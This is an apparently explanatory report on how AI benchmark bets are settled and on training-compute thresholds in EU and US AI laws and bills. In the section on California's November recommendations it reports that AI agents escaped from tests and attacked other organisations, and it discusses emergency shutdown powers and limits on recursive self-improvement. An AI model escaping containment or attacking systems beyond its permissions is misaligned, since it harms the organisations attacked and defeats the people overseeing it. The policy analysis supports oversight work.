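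Astra's score did not qualify for the foundation's main cash prize either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible program to score 100%, and entrants must submit it through the contest site Kaggle. ARC Prize lists those entries separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because they run under much stricter compute limits.

### Two solutions or five

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, of which over 600 remain unsolved. For FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Epoch AI released in September 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, and the attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work, whichever comes first.

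In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
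| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI keeps Astra's official score at two, or 3%, because the additional attempts did not follow the test's rules. Every solution to the other three problems Astra solved cost more than $300, so none would have counted even if the rules had allowed more attempts on the same budget. A cap of $400 per attempt would have allowed a solution to one of these problems, $500 to two and $700 to all three. But even with a higher cap, Astra might not have solved all five problems with one attempt at each, because it also failed at least once on each of these three.

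The total cost depends even more on the wording. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all attempts, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. A bettor who claimed that AI could solve five of these problems for $2,000 would be right only if the bet excluded the cost of failed attempts.

Unlike the o3 question, the test has a rule for models without a public price. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch recalculates the cost once actual prices are known, and counts a solution only if it still cost at most $300. Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247. A price 22% higher would have disqualified the $247 solution, and a price 38% higher would have disqualified both.

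More of the 68 problems would count as solved if the question allowed solutions by people or AI systems using any method. Epoch AI had counted 17 such problems by October 29, 2026, including many from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

### Time, money, attempts and software

These cases show that a time limit has to specify whether it applies to each problem or the whole test, and whether it measures elapsed time or machine-hours, because either gap can change whether a result qualifies. On the unpublished set, o3 took 1.3 minutes per puzzle with six samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024. A limit of 15 minutes per puzzle would have allowed both, although the second used 172 times as much compute.

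For a spending limit, the parties need to agree on a price list, a date, and what to do if the model has no price. They also need to decide whether failed runs count towards the total. Counting them makes sense if the limit is meant to test how much it costs to get a result. If it is meant to test whether a successful run can be cheap, the cost of that run is enough, but the success rate should be reported with it.

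A limit on attempts has to distinguish a new attempt from more work on the same one. Christiano allowed a system to write many candidate proofs as long as it chose one to submit. Under that rule, o3's 1,024 samples would count as one attempt. A person who runs the system a hundred times and picks the best score has made a hundred attempts, because picking by score requires knowing which answers were right.

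A bet that "a model" will pass a test doesn't specify what outside software the model may use, so the rules should cover the harness, internet access and any tools. OpenAI's Olympiad model had no tools. The models in FrontierMath Erdős have no internet access, but they can run code, use a computer algebra system and search 476,000 mathematics papers. ARC Prize also tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write programs for each game, and attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

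### Settling by the letter or by the intent

Even carefully written terms can change in meaning when a benchmark changes its scoring. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* already depended on the public leaderboard. The market's author was annoyed because traders had bet on the original meaning of a 50% score. The author would probably have preferred to apply the old rules, but ARC Prize doesn't publish enough data to calculate the old scores, so the author accepted the new ones.

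The same change complicated Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which requires a model to score "at or above the human baseline". ARC Prize had based that baseline on the second-best person at each level and now uses the median. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize says Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency. But traders had understood the baseline as a score of 100%, and Astra's best score was 99.9%. The question's literal wording refers to the score, so it favours "No" on that result, although someone who wanted to know whether AI would play these games as efficiently as ordinary people would reasonably answer "Yes".

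Traders in the Olympiad market could ask the two people who had made the bet, and under the market's description the question would resolve "Yes" if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025 one trader argued on Manifold that a gold-level score by a new model on the 2024 problems should settle the bet "at least in spirit", provided that the model had never seen them. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

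Most public markets need another arrangement. Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide whether an event meets the criteria, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet in which the parties named the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as adjudicator in case they disagreed. They also avoided the problem on Polymarket by dropping the open-source condition.

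When the terms set an explicit compute limit, following their wording is usually fairer than following their intent. Traders who bet "No" on the o3 question may have done so because they expected a high score to cost too much, and waiving the cap would have taken away their winnings. Intent is more useful where the terms leave a gap, such as a missing price or a new scoring method. Relying on it works best when the author explains the purpose before anyone knows the result.

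The person who wrote the question about publicly accessible models explained its intent only when defending the resolution. The question was meant to test whether a model could solve the problems without receiving outside information about the solutions. That left open the possibility that somebody would later find a better way to prompt one of the same models. The question writer thought this extremely unlikely, but offered to pay "Yes" bettors twice their missed winnings if the same prompting method also achieved gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems.

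## Which models do the compute thresholds in law cover?

Legislators use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers must publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents or pay for audits. The EU's AI Act contains a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law with a threshold of 10^26. Under the state laws, the developer's revenue then determines how much it must do. Members of Congress proposed other tests in 2026. One proposal would ban "superintelligent" AI, and its published summary contains no compute figure.

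### The presumption in the EU

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. A model above that figure that can only transcribe speech doesn't count. Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

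If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legal test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

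Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If a company used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on poor data and the model scored far below the leading ones, those scores would be the obvious evidence, since the legal test compares models by capability. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

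The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 operations in the stricter category, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. When deciding, it considers other evidence, such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers many more models than the American threshold of 10^26. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above the EU threshold by June 2025, and adds that far fewer exceed 10^26.

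### One definition in three states

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They apply to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A weather model doesn't meet this definition, even if training it took 10^27 operations. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

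A developer can come under these laws before its model is finished. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. A company that begins a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. If it stops at 9 × 10^25, it has not produced a frontier model, so most of a frontier developer's duties do not apply to it.

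In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report can be short, because it has to cover only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not punish safety staff for raising concerns about catastrophic risk.

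A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The company must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

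California's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the penalty section. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes what smaller developers must publish as a "high-level transparency report", which suggests that legislators wanted the requirement to be light.

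New York first passed a law with a different test and then adopted California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

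Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It uses the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory only in 2028.

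### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to replace these state rules with a federal law. Their first draft, from June 2026, applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They changed this revenue test before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July.

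The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Above it, the bill sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI, both added up over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
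- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also let a government-licensed organisation assess its safety measures on a continuing basis.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The size tests also don't limit the bill's emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A start-up with no revenue could therefore receive such an order.

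The definitions in HB9925 depend on compute, revenue and spending, although capability matters for an emergency order. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, instead describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. The bill had not passed either chamber when Saxena wrote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on July 23, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

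### Anthropic's draft and the superintelligence ban

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026, and a draft bill it was reportedly offering to lawmakers later leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, finds that the draft has stronger transparency rules, weaker enforcement and a broader override of state laws than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, defended parts of the draft but called its rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the draft falls short of Anthropic's June framework. These comments don't establish whether either document contains a compute threshold. If the draft does contain one, weak rulemaking powers would probably leave any change to Congress.

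*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their proposal, defines the systems it covers by their capabilities and gives no compute figure. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The proposal would ban developing or deploying such a system, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

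This definition has an advantage over a compute threshold because a developer could not avoid it by reaching the same capability with less compute. But the summary doesn't specify which people, tasks or tests to use for the comparison, and a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do before training it. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a criminal law. The proposal would also pause "advanced AI development," which the summary doesn't define, until a new federal agency is running. The full bill might still need a numerical threshold for the pause. Sanders and Casar announced the proposal on September 3 and had not introduced the bill by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

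The table leaves out Anthropic's proposals because their coverage test is unclear.

| Law or bill | Compute figure | Additional test | Who has duties | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23, as a guide | Generates text, images or video | Provider | Documentation and copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None | Provider | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks |
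| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 | None | Frontier developer | Transparency and incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Large frontier developer | Safety framework, plus a yearly audit in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | None | Frontier developer | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Large frontier developer | Safety framework and yearly audit |
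| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Very large frontier developer | Continuing outside assessment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposal) | None in the summary | Human-level or dangerous capabilities | Everyone | Do not develop or deploy |

### Revenue, spending and the price of a run

Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $194 million at the H100 rental price of early October 2026, so no developer crosses the American threshold by accident. A start-up can pay for such a run with investors' money long before it has many customers. Under the states' revenue test, that start-up is exempt from the longer list of duties until its revenue is high enough.

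The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $100 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a start-up with little revenue of its own can still qualify if a rich parent company controls it. A minority investor's revenue counts only if that investor has control. Revenue from outside AI also counts, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to include its grocery sales.

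A revenue test wouldn't spare many large research universities, which take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. New York therefore exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. A Massachusetts university whose model operated in New York wouldn't qualify. California's law has no exemption for universities.

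The FRONTIER Act's spending test would suit a university better than a revenue test, because a university could have $10 billion in revenue and still spend much less than $1 billion on AI in three years. A supporter argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large AI investments protects smaller innovators. It does protect companies that spend little. At October 2026 prices, a company with few other AI costs could rent enough chips for five runs of 10^26 operations and still spend less than $1 billion. But the bill's revenue floor is only $50 million over three years, so a heavily funded start-up could count as large under the bill and not under state law.

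Legislators have also tried setting thresholds based on the cost of compute. New York's original law applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At $2.77 per chip-hour, a run just above 10^26 operations would have met both conditions if it used 16-bit numbers, but with 8-bit numbers it would have cost about $97 million and the law would not have covered it.

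A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly joined the same two figures with "or" instead of "and". It would cover a developer that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on hardware rented at $4.50 an hour, because the run would cost $190 million. It would not cover a developer that trained the same model at $1.70 an hour, because the run would cost only $72 million.

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dealt with part of this problem. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the developer would have used the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. This would have removed the effect of private discounts and later price changes, but the developer would still have chosen how to estimate the average.

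### Three invented developers

Northbank is a laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years. Its only model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train. Northbank has no duties under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because its revenue and spending matter only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. In the EU, it has the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model, and the Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk.

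If Northbank also trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer in all three states. Its safety framework would have to cover the larger model but not the smaller one, even if Northbank had distilled the smaller model from the larger. New York's original law would probably have covered the distilled model too. It had a separate threshold of $5 million in compute costs for smaller models with similar capabilities, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Northbank's small model would have cost about $16 million at $2.77 an hour.

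Kestrel is a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years, most of it investors' money, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California, New York and Illinois it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it only has to publish the shorter transparency report and report incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act it would count as large, because its revenue over 36 months is $60 million, above the $50 million floor. If it made $15 million a year, the total would be $45 million, and it would avoid the framework and audit. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so Kestrel would have the full duties if it offered the model there.

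Harrow is a software firm with $2 billion in annual revenue. It takes another company's open model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it using 10^25 more. In the EU, Harrow normally doesn't become the provider of a new model, because the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

In the three states, Harrow's duties depend on whether a second company must count the original developer's operations, which SB 53's wording leaves unclear. The more likely reading is that it doesn't have to, so Harrow would have no duties. Under the other reading, Harrow's total is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a large frontier developer with every duty on the list. The early version of SB 1047 avoided this uncertainty by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, and Harrow would have been below it.

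The FRONTIER Act would make Harrow's position harder to work out. The bill's compute total includes any "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, serious enough to require a new risk assessment. Its examples include releasing a model's parameters and adding a feature, neither of which necessarily involves training. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria.

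### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 through a delegated act, a form of legislation that the Commission drafts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can change the guide figure of 10^23 more easily, by revising its own guidelines.

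California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about SB 53's definitions, but the definitions change only if the Legislature passes an amendment. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It may also recommend changing the $500 million revenue figure.

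New York lets its supervising office, part of the Department of Financial Services, make rules to implement the RAISE Act. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to replace 10^26 with another number. A new threshold would therefore almost certainly require an amendment, which the office can recommend in the annual reports it must publish from 2028. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must recommend updates to that state's law in its annual reports from 2029.

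The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds, but not lower them, without a vote in Congress. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. Any increase would require public notice and a chance to comment, and would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

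The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements could make smaller training runs more dangerous, a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was found to give useful help with a biological weapon, the Commission could designate it under EU law. The Under Secretary could not lower the American threshold to include it, and the Secretary's emergency power would not apply because the model would not be a frontier model. Congress would have to amend the law. The states might be unable to act in the meantime, because the bill would bar them from imposing new reporting, auditing and transparency duties on developers about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

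## Does training compute still pick out the models that matter?

The FRONTIER Act allows its threshold of 10^26 operations to be raised but not lowered, which makes sense only if dangerous models will always take at least that much compute to train. In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. He was speaking during a dispute over a lower American threshold of 10^25, and his statement bears on an older argument about how well training compute predicts what a model can do.

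### The case for the measure

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main arguments for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. It is a number rather than a judgement, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify a regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions the model needs.

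The correlation has a well-known basis. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they divided the compute well between a larger model and more data, the loss followed a simple rule:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under this rule, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute reduces loss by about 11%. The rule held over such a wide range that developers could use small runs to predict the results of large ones. But loss measures a model's average prediction error over all kinds of text, and doesn't reveal whether the model can find a flaw in a bank's software. The rule also describes only one way of training, and a better method gives a lower loss for the same compute.

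The strongest practical argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is complete, and by then a thief could steal the parameters or the developer could be using the model internally. A threshold also spares most developers because compute is expensive. Even a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million at the H100 rental price of October 2026, so a hobbyist or a typical university group doesn't need to read the law.

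### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperforms Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Falcon's training used 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama's used about 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many, for Llama.

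Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Without such predictions, legislators can't show that risk rises sharply at 10^25, 10^26 or any other number. She recommends adjusting thresholds as new models appear and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

Her objection applies more strongly to some laws than to others. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if other evidence shows that it belongs with the most advanced ones. The American state laws don't allow this. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, however well it performs on a test of hacking or biology. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter doesn't cover this case, because a filter is useful only if few dangerous models fall below its threshold.

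### Claude models below 10^26

McCandlish's statement suggests that many capable models do fall below the threshold. However, he gave no figures for individual models and didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute, and the counting convention alone can halve a total.

Distillation could matter even more. Suppose a company trained one large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and used it to teach three smaller ones, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations of its own. The usual convention leaves out the teacher's training, so three of the four models would fall below 10^26, although all three depended on a run well above it. A regulator could cover them by extending the rules to models distilled from a frontier model, as New York's original law did. If Anthropic instead trained most of its 2026 models from scratch with less than 10^26 operations, only a lower threshold or a different kind of test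 would cover them. McCandlish's statement is compatible with both explanations.

In either case, California's law would still apply to Anthropic at least in part, because a single model above 10^26 is enough to make it a large frontier developer. But a transparency report would be voluntary for each Claude model below the threshold.

The statement is also a company's claim about its own products, made during a political argument, and outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's records. It shouldn't settle a bet about how much compute was used to train a particular model. It is still useful evidence about the threshold, because Anthropic knows the figures and is drawing attention to a gap in rules that apply to Anthropic itself.

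### How better algorithms age a threshold

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in a model's design, data or training method that lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If developers need g times less compute each year, the amount needed after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

A tenfold saving then takes 12 ÷ log10(g) months. The table applies three rates to a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California adopted its threshold:

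| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold saving | Same capability at the end of 2026 | Same capability in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

McCandlish's claim is plausible even at the slowest rate, which would let a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 match one trained with 3.2 × 10^26 in September 2025.

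The slowest rate in the table is also close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes 27 months, with an interval of 17 months to almost four years. They measured how well models predict text, so their results don't establish how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous skill is falling. Projecting the table's fastest rate to 2028 is especially speculative, because few trends that fast last.

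The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A run of 10^26 operations was a fifth the size of Grok 4's in 2025. After two more years of that growth, a 10^26 run would use less than 1% as much compute as the largest run.

Whether a fixed threshold becomes too low or too high therefore depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to cover only the leading models needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise its threshold of 10^25. California's law is about catastrophic risk, which is a reason to lower its threshold of 10^26. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind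 the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Letting an agency change the compute threshold would avoid waiting for that legislation. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Government Operations Agency replace the bill's compute thresholds from 2027, and would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to address the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

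Opponents of adjustable thresholds worry about how regulators might use them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes a critic of the FRONTIER Act who accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The July bill allows only increases, however, so a regulator couldn't use that power to extend the bill to smaller open models.

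### Reinforcement learning and inference

Even an up-to-date threshold treats all training operations alike. California counts operations used for reinforcement learning, though these may affect a model differently from operations in the main training run. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Two models could each be trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, with 2% used for reinforcement learning in one and 50% in the other. The second might be much better at breaking into computers, but a regulator who saw only the totals would have no reason to examine it first.

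Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses for inference. The second International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose models had improved over the previous year partly because they used more compute before answering (Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026)). OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it generated more samples per puzzle, with no additional training.

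Running a model can take as much compute as training it. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 10^26 operations are enough for 5 × 10^14 tokens. A million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would generate that many in just under four months. A company could use the copies to search for software flaws the whole time without changing the model's legal status.

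Training compute still matters, because more inference usually helps most when the model is already good. But a model's danger also depends on who runs it and how much hardware they have. A rule about the finished model can't account for that unless it requires testing with a large inference budget.

### The dispute over 10^25

At the end of November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He spoke after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold. He argues that the threshold would cover developers of less capable systems, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than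 smaller rivals.

His factor of 100 depends on which models he compares. Grok 4, whose training run was still the largest publicly known in July 2026, used about 50 times the proposed threshold. If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold. A threshold set only slightly below the largest runs would miss those models, even though Sacks presumably counts Anthropic among the leading developers.

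His argument about costs is stronger. Safety rules have fixed costs, such as writing a framework or hiring an auditor, that are no lower for smaller models. If compliance cost $2 million, that would be about 10% of the cost of renting the computers for a run of 10^25 operations, 1% for 10^26 and 0.1% for 10^27. The expense would matter to a small company training at 10^25 but hardly at all to a large laboratory training at 10^27.

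Anthropic replied that the lower threshold would bind Anthropic itself most. This fits McCandlish's statement, since a company with many models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have many more releases under the rules. But the reply doesn't fully answer Sacks, because Anthropic could have the most covered models and still spend a smaller share of its income on compliance than a start-up with one.

Evidence from Europe suggests that a threshold of 10^25 would cover few developers. The models that Epoch AI had counted at or above that level by June 2025 came from only 12 developers. Those that offer their models in the EU already have duties there, so a similar American rule would add less to their costs than Sacks implies. The number of developers above the threshold will grow as compute becomes cheaper, though, and an American law would also cover companies that stay out of Europe.

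A revenue test can protect small companies without raising the compute threshold. A committee added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later raised the minimum to $500 million. With the same test, a federal threshold of 10^25 would impose the more expensive duties on Anthropic and few of the companies Sacks worries about. However, a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt from those duties.

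### California's November recommendations

California was reconsidering its rules at the same time. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, and Newsom released it on November 18.

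*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these main recommendations includes a figure for training compute, either the 10^26 threshold or a replacement for it.

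Descriptions of who would have to follow the standards also vary. The Governor of California refers to all AI companies. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, describes standards for every large frontier company. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* refers to major developers of advanced models. If legislators reuse SB 53's definitions, who has to comply will still depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company whose models all stay below it would avoid the new standards as well as SB 53's existing ones.

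In a June 2025 report, a group of experts advised California legislators not to rely on a model's size alone, but also to consider risk evaluations and how widely people use the model (described in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*).

Some of the gaps that the 2026 attacks exposed have little to do with compute. SB 53 mainly requires developers to report incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself make a developer report an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The November report's proposals would expand the list of incidents that must be reported and shorten the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,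 Anthropic releases*.

The proposal on self-improvement uses compute differently. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they devote to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The cap would apply to work in progress, including inference, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training smaller models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar idea as a way to slow development.

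Capping the share of a company's chips used for automated research is a weak limit when the total grows. A 20% cap would let a company with 100,000 chips use 20,000 for this research, or 60,000 if it tripled its stock. Companies might also relabel their research as something else, as Wiblin points out. An agent that repairs a company's training software might be doing AI research or ordinary maintenance, and the law would need to specify which.

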